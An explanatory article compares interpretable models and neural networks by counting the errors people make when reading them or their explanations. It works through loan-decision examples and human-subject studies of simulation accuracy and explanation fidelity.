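# Interpretable models and neural networks compared when human error is counted

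## The models, their explanations and the errors people make with them

Interpretable machine learning deals with models whose workings a person can follow. A model is a program, fitted to past cases, that turns the features of a new case, such as an applicant's income, into an output, such as approve or refuse. Researchers usually classify models as interpretable or opaque by their form. Decision trees, linear models and additive models count as interpretable, while neural networks, which pass the features through layers of intermediate calculations, count as opaque. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft software package built around this division, with both "glassbox" models and tools for explaining existing black boxes.

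Researchers rarely base this division on observations of people using the models. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people took part in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers, reported a human study. A keyword search will miss some studies, but hardly enough to change the conclusion that they are rare. A clerk who misreads a transparent model still gets the wrong answer, and only an experiment with people can show how often that happens.

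### One loan decision as a tree, an additive model and a network

In this example, a lender knows each applicant's yearly income, existing debt and years in their current job. One applicant earns $40,000, owes $16,000 and has been in the job for three years. The three models below are illustrations, with numbers small enough to check by hand.

A decision tree reaches a prediction through a sequence of yes/no questions about the input. Its depth is the largest number of questions on any path, so this one has depth 2:

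- Is the debt above $15,000?
  - If yes: has the applicant held the job for at least five years? Yes, approve; no, refuse.
  - If no: is the income at least $30,000? Yes, approve; no, refuse.

The applicant's debt is above the threshold and three years is too short, so the tree's output is "refuse". Reaching this output takes two comparisons and no arithmetic. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) gives a real tree of this kind, the START triage scheme, which emergency medical technicians memorise and apply in seconds.

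A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per input feature:

score = β₀ + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(years in job)

Here β₀ is a constant and each f is a shape curve, which shows what one feature contributes to the prediction. For a yes/no decision, the logistic function turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and the output is "approve" when the probability is at least 0.5, meaning the score is at least zero. The statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani introduced the form in the 1980s. Because each curve depends on a single feature, anyone can plot it, and *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) gives this as the reason GAMs are interpretable.

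Suppose the income curve rises until $40,000 and then stays flat, the debt curve stays at +0.6 up to $10,000 and then drops by 0.25 for each further $1,000, and the curve for years in the job rises steeply at first and then levels off. The applicant's values on these curves are +0.5 for income, −0.9 for debt and −0.2 for years in the job. With a constant of +0.1, they sum to −0.5, which gives a probability of about 0.38, so the output is again "refuse".

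Logistic regression is the GAM in which every curve is a straight line. With money in thousands of dollars, a version for the loan might be 0.5 + 0.05 × income − 0.2 × debt + 0.1 × years, which comes to −0.4 for this applicant. Each extra $1,000 of debt lowers the total by 0.2 however much the applicant owes, whereas on the GAM's curve the first $10,000 has no effect. Letting the curves bend typically makes the model more accurate, according to *Interpretable Prediction and Feature Selection for Survival Analysis* (2024). It also means the reader has to consult a plot instead of a single weight.

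The neural network has one hidden layer with two units, A and B:

A = the larger of 0 and (0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt + 0.2)

B = the larger of 0 and (0.3 × debt − 0.4 × years − 1)

score = A − 0.8 × B + 0.5

For the applicant, A is 1.0 and B is 2.6, so the score is −0.58, the probability is about 0.36 and the output is "refuse". In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave people similar networks as worksheets with one page per layer. People had to multiply, add and keep the larger of 0 and the total, then at the end convert the result to a probability and compare it with 0.5. The worksheet for logistic regression had the same layout but only one round of sums.

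The extra round lets the network make the effect of debt depend on job tenure, which a GAM of single-feature curves cannot do. For this applicant, paying off $1,000 raises the network's score by 0.44. For someone with the same income and debt but ten years in the job, unit B is at zero and the same payment raises the score by only 0.2.

### Reading a model and reading an explanation of it

The tree, the curves and the network's equations each describe their model completely, so anyone who follows them without error gets the model's output. Practical networks are far too large for a person to work through, so their users get a post-hoc explanation, a description of the model made after training. It may be a list of how much each feature contributed to one decision, or a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven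 and Shavlik, 1995) presented an early method for building surrogates, the TREPAN algorithm, which queries a network and grows a decision tree that approximates its outputs.

If the lender decides with the network and gives staff the depth-2 tree as a summary of it, staff can read the tree perfectly and still give bad advice. The tree and the network both refuse the applicant, who then asks what would help. Staff would say that paying off $1,000 is enough, because a debt of $15,000 is no longer above the tree's threshold and the income is sufficient. That would be correct if the tree made the decision, but the network's score at $15,000 is −0.14, which is still a refusal. The debt has to fall by a little over $1,300 in total before the network's output changes.

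Fidelity is the share of cases in which an explanation gives the same output as the model it explains. The systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) records that surrogates are commonly evaluated by comparing their outputs with those of the black box. Some studies compare them only near a single input. Model accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's output matches the truth, here whether the borrower repays. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar show that a simplified model can be as accurate as the original without being very faithful to it. On a credit-default dataset, they replaced a fitted equation with a rule that kept only the direction of each retained feature's effect. The rule predicted default as well as the equation did (0.381 against 0.380 on the area under the precision–recall curve), but its agreement with the equation's ranking of borrowers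 was only 0.744, where 1 means an identical order.

### Predicting an output and changing it

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two tasks that test a person's understanding of a model. In forward simulation, a person predicts what the model will output for a given input, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, a person changes an input so that the model's output changes. The explanation shown can be the model itself or a post-hoc one, so the same experiment can include both trees and networks. With the GAM, the counterfactual task only requires moving along one curve. At a debt of $14,000, the debt reading is −0.4, the other readings don't change, and the total reaches zero, just enough for approval.

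"Counterfactual simulation" also has a second meaning. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, give people an input that someone else has already edited and ask them to predict the new output, because this scales better than asking people for creative edits. Slack and colleagues' "what if" task works the same way. This version is really forward simulation on a similar input, and it is easier in one respect because participants don't have to find the edit themselves. Scores from the two versions should therefore be reported separately.

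Simulation accuracy is the share of cases in which a person correctly predicts the model's output. If a network is right about 90% of borrowers, a skilled loan officer could reach 90% simulation accuracy just by judging who will repay, without knowing anything about the network. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced their test cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong. They also tested people on cases that had not been explained to them, because many explanations reveal the model's output.

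| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Model accuracy | the model's output with the truth |
| Fidelity | the explanation's output with the model's output |
| Simulation accuracy | the person's prediction with the model's output |
| Accuracy in use | the person's final answer, reached with the model, with the truth |

### Four ways to a wrong decision

When a lender turns away someone who would have repaid, the fault can lie in four places.

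The model may be wrong about the world. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) retells the case of a pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A reader who follows such a model repeats its mistake, but a reader who can see the asthma term may catch it.

The explanation may be wrong about the model, as with the $1,000 of debt. This can happen even when fidelity is high. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so a surrogate that uses race could match most of the model's outputs and still misstate how the model reaches them.

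The person may misread or miscalculate. They may take the wrong branch of the tree, read the GAM's debt curve at the wrong point, or lose a minus sign in unit B of the network and carry the mistake into the final sum.

A person may also read everything correctly and still act badly on it. They may follow the model's output when it is wrong, which is called overreliance, or override a correct output, which damages the decision just as much. A loan officer who knows that the applicant starts a much better paid job next month has information that is not in any of the three features, and has to decide how much weight to give it.

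These errors can cancel, as when a decision tree would wrongly refuse a good borrower but the clerk takes the wrong branch and approves the loan. More importantly, the choice of model changes where errors arise. A tree or GAM that people read directly has no explanation error. With a large network and a short summary, people don't have to do the arithmetic, but they can be misled by errors in the summary.

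### Lipton's objection and Rudin's reply

Lipton disputes the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. The article divides transparency into three properties: simulatability, which means a person can step through the whole model in reasonable time; decomposability, which means each part has an intuitive meaning; and algorithmic transparency, which means the training procedure is understood. People can disagree about how long is reasonable, but human capacity is so limited that every family of models includes some that no one could step through in that time. Lipton therefore concludes that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", and that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree.

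The loan network can be written with nine numbers, while a full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 questions. But a prediction for any one applicant uses only ten of those questions, and Lipton accounts for this by distinguishing the size of a model from the work that one prediction takes. This distinction matters for the tasks above because forward simulation on a big tree means following one path, while finding a change that flips the output may mean searching many.

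Later work gives examples. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) considers the simple boundary y = x. A decision tree can reproduce it only with a mass of if-then rules, which are about as informative to a person as a neural network's weights. *BAM* (2026) makes the same point about GAMs, whose newer fitting methods produce free-form curves that can be difficult to interpret on their own. Lumadjeng and colleagues began with a loan-default equation that multiplies 42 features together, which hardly anyone could use even though every part of it is visible.

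All three examples are based on how the model looks. Lumadjeng and colleagues tested four shortened versions of their classifiers on 36 respondents. For every version, 92–100% of answers about the direction of a feature's effect were correct, even though people found the simplified rules easier than the equation. How easy a model feels to use is different from how many errors people make with it, and this question was too easy to reveal differences in error between the versions.

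Rudin argues against deploying a black box and explaining it afterwards in criminal justice, medicine and other high-stakes fields. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misleads in the other 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which those are. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation. Rudin adds that choosing one often sacrifices negligible accuracy on structured data with meaningful features, and suggests a rule barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

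Rudin argues that data-entry errors are a problem for COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, because it needs more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms contain a mistake. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%, compared with 3% for a form with three entries. This is a strong argument for short forms, but it has less to do with the type of model, since a tree with 130 features would be equally affected and the three-feature loan network would not. COMPAS is also an awkward example of an opaque model, because Rudin says its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

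Rudin and Lipton agree more than the titles of their articles suggest. Rudin also denies that interpretability has an all-purpose definition, and criticizes trees that use 200 conditions where five would do. They disagree about giving up predictive power. Lipton warns against sacrificing it out of prejudice against new methods, while Rudin has not yet found a high-stakes problem that requires the sacrifice. Both also make assumptions about users that neither article tests on people. Rudin assumes that small models of a familiar form lead to fewer mistakes, and Lipton assumes that size matters more than form.

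A model that is simple to calculate may not be easier for people to predict. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked them to predict which of two new posts it would rank higher. Accuracy averaged 85% when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it as people would, and 54%, barely above guessing, for the rest. The predictable group included a language model that rated how factual a post sounded, but not a simple count of first-person pronouns. Participants worked from examples and never read a model, so the result is only weak evidence about a clerk who can read a decision tree or an additive model's curves. For that clerk, the usual order, with trees and additive models ahead of neural networks, is still a hypothesis,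 and it has to hold separately for predicting an output, changing it and deciding whether to follow it.

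## Measures that include the person's error

A lender choosing between a tree and a network wants to know how often staff will reach the right decision with each. Model accuracy omits the staff's mistakes and simulation accuracy omits the model's, but for a yes/no decision, a short formula from elementary probability combines the two. The formula is an illustration, not a published measure, and it applies to someone who has to work out the model's output and then acts on the result.

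### Accuracy in use for a yes/no decision

Let a be model accuracy and s be simulation accuracy. The person's final answer is right when the model is right and they read it correctly. It is also right when the model is wrong and they misread it, because with only two possible answers the misreading turns a wrong output into the right one. If the person's errors are independent of the model's, accuracy in use (H) is

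H = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

Someone tossing a coin would be right half the time, so only the part of an accuracy above 0.5 is worth anything. Doubling an accuracy and subtracting 1 puts it on a scale where a coin scores 0 and perfection scores 1. On that scale the formula becomes a product:

2H − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2s − 1)

A person who reads the model no better than chance therefore decides no better than chance, however good the model is.

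The worksheet experiment by Slack and colleagues gives realistic values for s. People got the tree's output right in 717 of 930 attempts (s = 0.77) and the network's in 556 of 930 (s = 0.60). Both models classified simple artificial data perfectly, so the model accuracies below are assumed rather than taken from the experiment.

| What the person reads | Model accuracy | Simulation accuracy | Accuracy in use |
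|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Network | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Surrogate tree for the network, fidelity 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 (against the surrogate) | 0.68 |

For the tree, 0.70 × 0.54 is about 0.38, which converts back to 0.69. For the network, 0.84 × 0.20 is about 0.17, which converts back to 0.58. The network is seven points more accurate than the tree, but people using it are about ten points less accurate. Even if the network never erred, people using it would reach only 0.60. The confidence intervals that Slack and colleagues report for s give 0.66 to 0.72 for the tree and 0.54 to 0.63 for the network, so sampling error alone would not reverse the order.

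The order reverses when software displays the output, because s is then close to 1 and the network's higher accuracy counts in full. The person only has to decide whether to follow the output, so this case requires measures of the decision's value.

The last row of the table adds an explanation with fidelity f. If s is the share of cases in which the person reads the explanation correctly, and the explanation's errors are also independent of the others, the formula gains a factor:

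2H − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2f − 1) × (2s − 1)

A surrogate that matches the network in 90% of cases cancels the network's advantage over the tree. The surrogate would need a fidelity of about 0.92 for the network to do as well as the tree. If researchers instead compare people's predictions with the network's output, s already includes the explanation's errors, and adding f would count them twice.

### Where the formula fails

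Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, H equals the formula's value plus twice the covariance between the model being right and the person reading it correctly. This covariance is the share of cases in which both happen, minus a × s.

The loan officer who simply judges who will repay might match the tree's output in 85% of the cases the tree gets right and 32% of those it gets wrong. With a model accuracy of 0.85, simulation accuracy is again 0.77, but accuracy in use is 0.82 instead of 0.69. Accuracy in use is higher because the officer disagrees with the tree more often when the tree is wrong, and in those cases disagreeing gives the correct answer.

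In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), people predicted a model's output on product reviews before and after seeing explanations. Their accuracy was already high beforehand, probably because anyone who can read a review can classify it without the model. Slack and colleagues largely prevented people from relying on prior knowledge by using artificial data with meaningless feature names, but loan officers and doctors do have such knowledge in their work.

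The covariance can also be negative. If a tree is most accurate at the end of its longest paths, and people make more mistakes following long paths, they will misread it mostly where it is right. With three possible answers, such as approve, refuse and refer to a manager, misreading a wrong output may produce another wrong answer, so the formula gives too high a figure.

Fidelity also needs care because researchers use the word for several different quantities. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one of them on 200 people. A simulated AI classified jagged curves based on a peak or valley hidden among similar bumps. Participants saw each curve with a heatmap marking where to look. The heatmap covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region, depending on the participant's group, and otherwise looked the same. After 20 practice curves with feedback,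 participants predicted the AI's classification of 20 more without feedback.

Average simulation accuracy was 0.690, 0.625, 0.544 and 0.525 in the four groups. The first drop was inconclusive, but accuracy clearly fell when overlap went from 85% to 70%. Reducing overlap further made no meaningful difference. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, though four levels are too few to locate it. Covering 70% of a peak does not mean that a heatmap gives the right output 70% of the time, so it would be a mistake to use overlap as the fidelity f in the formula.

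Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, some predicted very well while others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 0.75. A lender whose staff averaged 0.69 might therefore have some people who can use the explanation and others who can't, and would want to know which. Some participants who predicted accurately still didn't understand the AI, and described the wrong pattern when asked what it used.

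### The user's error before and after

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, define interpretability as a change in the user's performance. A procedure, such as an explanation method, passes information to a user, and it is δ-interpretable for that user if

error after ≤ δ × error before

A smaller δ means the information helped more, and a δ above 1 means it did harm. Suppose a clerk working alone makes the right loan decision 60% of the time, an error of 0.40. Working out the tree's output lowers the error to 0.31, so δ is 0.31/0.40, or about 0.78. Working out the network's output by hand raises the error to 0.42, so δ is 1.05 and the clerk would do better without the network.

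The error can concern any task with a measurable result. In one example from Dhurandhar and colleagues, a semiconductor engineer studied a list of rules from a model and then improved the yield of a manufacturing process. When the task is the final decision, δ includes errors in the model and the explanation, as well as the person's misreadings and bad judgements about when to follow the output. It doesn't separate these sources, so a poor δ doesn't show what to repair.

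The "user" may also be a simple model, as it is in most of the experiments in *TIP*. In one, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, passed information to a linear model that predicts how pleasant a smell is. The linear model had to remain linear, so any improvement came from the information rather than from a change in its form. In another, on handwritten digits, the most complex teacher model was not the best one for a simple model to learn from. A person, unlike the linear model, has no fixed form and may improve just by practising the task, so an experiment with people needs a control group that practises without the explanation.

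An extended definition adds robustness, meaning that the improvement should persist when the inputs change slightly. This is useful for credit scoring, where applicants have reasons to alter their own figures.

### Agreement between the user and the model

A stricter definition appears in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* by Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025). It compares two routes from an applicant's data to an answer in the user's own terms. On the first, the model computes its output and someone translates it, say from a probability of 0.36 to "refuse". On the second, someone translates the inputs, and the user reasons from them to an answer. The model m is interpretable for a user h if both routes always lead to the same place:

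translate(m(x)) = h(translate(x)) for every input x

Barbiero and colleagues call this inference equivariance. Under their definition, interpretability depends on both the model and the user, so the same network can be interpretable to its designer but not to a clerk. If the routes agree only for some inputs, the model is partly interpretable. The share of inputs on which they agree is the simulation accuracy, s, so the definition formalizes s without adding a new measure.

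A complete check is usually impossible, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of features. An image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. That is too many to test, although Barbiero and colleagues are wrong to say it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. They show that a feasible check requires a small set of concepts that preserves everything relevant to the output, and a translation that keeps each concept's meaning.

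The depth-2 loan tree meets this requirement easily. Its three yes/no questions divide all applicants into four groups, so four test cases could cover them if the clerk treats everyone in a group alike. A GAM with smooth curves has no such short list of cases, so experimenters test a sample and report the rate of agreement.

Equivariance does not measure whether the answer the user and model share is correct, or how long the user took to reach it. A user who reaches the model's answer for unrelated reasons, like the loan officer who judges repayment directly, still gets a perfect score.

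### The gain from an explanation

A control group without the explanation would expose such a user. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, define explanation utility as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

People predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. Hase and Bansal had used the same subtraction in 2020, testing people before and after they saw explanations. The survey adds a similar measure for repairs, called debugging utility, which is the share of model errors people fix with the explanation minus the share they fix without it.

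*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) uses a ratio instead of a difference. Participants studied images and the model's outputs, either with or without explanations, and then predicted its outputs for new images without seeing any explanations. The score is participants' accuracy after training with explanations divided by accuracy after training without them, combined over training sets of different sizes. A score of 1 means the explanations had no effect.

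The choice between subtracting, dividing and comparing errors can change which explanation comes out ahead, as these invented results show:

| Simulation accuracy | Difference | Ratio of accuracies | Ratio of errors (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| From 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.50 |

The upper explanation has the larger gain in accuracy, while the lower one halves the remaining errors. A study should report both accuracies so that readers can calculate any of the three measures.

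Colin and colleagues tested heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image a network relies on, with 1,150 participants and found that the benefit depended heavily on the task. One method, GradCAM, scored 1.34 when the network told huskies from wolves by the background, which is easy to see in a heatmap. The same method scored 0.90 on a set of everyday images, half of which the network had misclassified. Standard scores for how faithfully a heatmap reflects the network did not predict which methods would help people. Each condition used different participants, because anyone tested first without explanations and then with them might improve through practice. Another control group saw an uninformative heatmap, in case any highlighting draws people's attention to the image.

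Explanations of simple models don't always help either. In the training phase of *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed. On new texts, they still predicted its output only slightly better than guessing, and the explanations didn't help, even for a linear model that adds up a weight for each word. That model has far more weights than the three-feature loan models, so the lack of benefit reflects its size more than its linear form.

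The gain in prediction accuracy from an explanation can mislead when it is used to compare model types. A tree that refuses every applicant with a large debt may be so easy to guess that showing it to staff adds little. Its explanation utility will then be low, although staff predict it almost perfectly. A network with strange outputs leaves much more room for improvement. The accuracy-in-use formula uses the accuracy people reach with the explanation, and the gain shows how much of that accuracy comes from the explanation.

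### Explanations that give the answer away

Hase and Bansal tested people on cases without explanations, so that the explanations could not give away the model's output. This method cannot be used to evaluate explanations that people are meant to consult case by case. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) propose a statistical correction instead.

For each case, a simulator (a person or another model) predicts the output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, the case counts as leaking. Within the leaking and the non-leaking cases separately, the researchers compute the simulator's accuracy with both minus its accuracy with the input alone. The score, LAS, is the plain average of the two gains:

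LAS = ½ × (gain in non-leaking cases + gain in leaking cases)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 25 points, while the other 20 lower it by 10. The overall gain is 18 points, but LAS is only 7.5 because it weights the two groups equally.

The correction changed the results considerably. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the simulator guessed the model's output correctly 92.3% of the time with explanations generated by one method, and 90.1% of the time with explanations written by people. But the generated explanations had an LAS of −1.3 points, against 14.7 for the human ones, because they made the output easy to guess mostly by stating it.

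Equal weighting can make the score depend heavily on a few cases. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak in about 85% of cases on this dataset and 97% on another. On the second dataset, half of the score would depend on the remaining 3% of cases. The measure also suits written justifications better than transparent models. A path through a decision tree ends at the output, and a GAM's contributions add up to it. Both would count as leaking, even though they are meant to lead the reader to the output. For these models, new cases that the person has to work through are a better safeguard.

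### Size and response time as stand-ins

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers often use measures they can compute instead. The oldest are measures of a model's size: the number of questions on a path, nodes in a tree, features, operations needed for one output, or kinks in a GAM's curves. Researchers who use them assume that a smaller model is easier to use, but the measures can rank the same models differently. For example, a tree with four questions about four features has fewer questions but more features than a tree with six questions about two features.

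Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, let people settle the matter. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the weight a model receives before anyone considers how well it fits the data. Here the weight comes from human response times:

score of a model = average over inputs of (maximum time − mean time people take to predict its output)

Lage and colleagues first trained hundreds of models and discarded those below an accuracy threshold. They then picked one of the rest, measured how fast people predicted its output, and used the result to estimate the scores of similar models and choose the next one to test. They needed only ten rounds of testing per dataset to search among up to 500 decision trees.

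Response times fell over the rounds on both datasets that people worked with. The search arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on data about edible and poisonous mushrooms, and at one with the fewest features on census data about income, so no single size measure would have picked out both trees. Lage and colleagues also found in a computer simulation that measuring the right property on a few inputs was better than measuring the wrong one precisely on many.

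This evidence is thin in two ways. The participants were machine learning researchers, recruited after a pilot on a crowdsourcing site produced answers too variable to be useful. The score also measures only time, so it would not detect a clerk who habitually takes the wrong branch of a tree but does so quickly. For neural networks, the procedure substitutes a small tree that imitates the network near one input, and Lage and colleagues tested that version only in simulation. That version would also miss the errors the small tree makes about the network, because it measures only how easy the tree is to read.

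### Language models as simulated users

A trained model can also take the person's place in the prediction task. Hase and colleagues used T5, a small language model, as their main simulator, and then three of them did the same task for 600 cases. Human and model judgements agreed moderately well on whether an explanation leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on whether it helped (0.29). Explanations that confused T5 often did not confuse the humans. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate simulator for each type of explanation and subtracts the score of a simulator trained without explanations.

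The choice of simulator can matter more than the choice of explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had two language models act as simulators, predicting another model's answers to yes/no questions. Seeing that model's explanations raised the weaker simulator's accuracy by about 0.30 and the stronger one's by about 0.15, with either of two kinds of explanation. The stronger simulator had less to gain because it already predicted better without explanations. A researcher who relied on the weaker simulator would therefore have judged the explanations about twice as helpful as a researcher who relied on the stronger one. People also predicted the answers better with the explanations.

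In September 2026, a replication study by Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, showed how a simulator can do well without using the explanation. They gave language models examples of a text classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and asked them to predict its output on new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's design, the classifier was right on half of the test texts and wrong on the other half, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators that had seen only the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. They were apparently misled by the same texts as the classifier. Balancing the test cases does not remove this form of the failure of independence described above.

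Adding explanations changed these predictions only a little. In a task to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons by their biographies, one method described the concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another used "professor" and "faculty". Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Three of the four simulators did slightly better with explanations, and the fourth did worse.

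Earlier work replaced class names with labels such as "Class 0" so that the simulator could not solve the task directly. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation that gives only the real name of each class. It beat every genuine method of the same type because it gave the simulator the meaning of the labels. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a check, using several simulators, testing more of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that a language model cannot easily solve by itself. Explanations made a clearer difference when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

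The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so the results may not hold for today's leading models. A stronger model might make more use of the explanation, and it would also solve more tasks without it.

Language models can also be too accurate to represent people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) and *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) both cite earlier experiments in which simulated participants showed "hyper-accuracy", answering more precisely than humans do. This could reverse the conclusion about trees and networks, because such a simulator doesn't make the errors that separate the two models. In the example above, a simulator that does the arithmetic correctly 99% of the time would give an accuracy in use of 0.84 for the tree and 0.91 for the network. People's simulation accuracy was 0.77 for the tree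 and 0.60 for the network, which gave an accuracy in use of 0.69 and 0.58.

Asking a language model to rate explanations avoids the arithmetic but doesn't measure people's errors. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model score explanations for qualities such as clarity and simplicity, and its ratings correlated well with human ones (0.693). But human ratings are a poor guide to human errors. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings tracked their simulation accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Hase and colleagues found that people's ratings had no clear relation to LAS and were most closely associated with whether the explanation gave the answer away.

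Simulated users are safer to use for preparing experiments. *UnexpectedParrots* describes a tool that runs a draft study on 50 simulated participants, so that researchers can revise the design before real people take part. The values of s still have to come from real people.

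## Working out a model's answer by hand

The simulation accuracies of 0.77 for trees and 0.60 for networks come from an experiment in which people ran the models by hand. In 2019 Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and paid each $3.50. Each person was asked to work out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, presented in random order. The analysis covers the 930 people who answered a simple addition question correctly and confirmed that they had really tried.

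### The worksheet experiment

Slack and colleagues made four datasets, each with two to five features. They generated points at random, rounded them to whole numbers and labelled each one by whether a single coordinate was negative. In three of the datasets they also rotated the points, so that the label depended on every feature.

If anything, the rotated data put the trees at a disadvantage. They suit logistic regression, whose boundary can be a straight line at any angle. Each question in a tree tests only one feature, so the tree has to approximate a slanted line in steps. Slack and colleagues set no limit on depth, and one of their trees for two features has a path of ten questions.

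The decision tree appeared as a flow chart. Logistic regression and the neural network appeared as fill-in worksheets, with inputs such as −218 or 147. The network had three hidden units, so with five features it required 18 multiplications, while logistic regression required five.

After giving an answer, participants saw the same model with one input slightly changed and had to give the new output. On this "what if" task, Slack and colleagues showed participants their earlier entries for the two arithmetic models but provided no blanks for new calculations. On both tasks, half of the right answers were "yes" and half were "no", so someone guessing would get about 465 of 930 right.

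| Correct answers out of 930 | Tree | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

People did clearly better with the tree than with the other two models in every row. The difference between logistic regression and the network is less certain. On the original input it was only 36 people, which is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Slack and colleagues corrected by multiplying every p-value by 28, which gives 1.3 here, so the unadjusted value was about 0.046. They suggest that the two results were close because the models' worksheets looked so alike. On the changed input, logistic regression was significantly easier, and the network's 499 correct answers could have come from guessing.

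People also took much less time on the changed input than on the original. Slack and colleagues see this as a sign that people reasoned about the change instead of running the whole model again. That is easy with a flow chart, because people can retrace the path with a finger. With the network, a change to one input affects all three hidden units, and people had nowhere to write the new values. The page layout may therefore explain some of the network's poor result on this task.

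### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a share k of people work out the output correctly and everyone else guesses. Half of the guesses are right, so

s = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2s − 1

The accuracy-in-use formula uses the same rescaling. On the original input, k is about 54% for the tree, 27% for logistic regression and 20% for the network. The tree's lead of 17 percentage points over the network before the correction therefore means that nearly three times as many people could run the tree as could run the network.

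The other two rows of results can be used to check the assumption that everyone either could run the model or was guessing. Someone who guesses twice is right both times in a quarter of cases, so if b is the share of people who got both answers right, k = (4b − 1)/3. If the assumption holds, all three rows should give the same k.

| Estimated share who could run the model | Tree | Logistic regression | Network |
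|---|---|---|---|
| From the original input | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| From the changed input | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| From both together | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

For the tree and logistic regression, the estimates agree to within three points. About half of the participants could apparently follow the tree on either input, and about a quarter could follow the logistic regression worksheet. The estimates for the network disagree, so dividing participants into two groups is too simple for that model. Of the 374 people who got the network's first output wrong, only 162 (43%) got the second one right, which is worse than guessing. They could see their earlier entries and may have carried the mistakes over.

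These figures come from people who were seeing the models for the first time, in a survey meant to last 20 to 30 minutes. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants never understood the arithmetic tasks. If a lender trained its staff, the share who could fill in a worksheet would presumably rise well above a quarter.

### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also wanted a number that would predict people's mistakes for any type of model. They proposed the operation count, the number of elementary operations a computer performs to produce one output. This measures the second kind of size in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the work needed for one prediction rather than the size of the whole model.

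Their example is a tree with two features. The input a = −80, b = 200 reaches its answer after five questions and takes 17 operations, while a = −64, b = 115 takes ten questions and 32 operations. For each question, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached the end of the path, and makes the comparison. A final lookup and check add two more operations, so a path of d questions takes 3d + 2. The loan tree, with two questions, would take eight.

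The count overstates human work on trees, because a person reading a flow chart doesn't consciously check whether the path has ended. It also gives comparing two whole numbers the same weight as multiplying −218 by a decimal. Slack and colleagues call the measure crude, and they tracked comparisons and arithmetic both separately and together.

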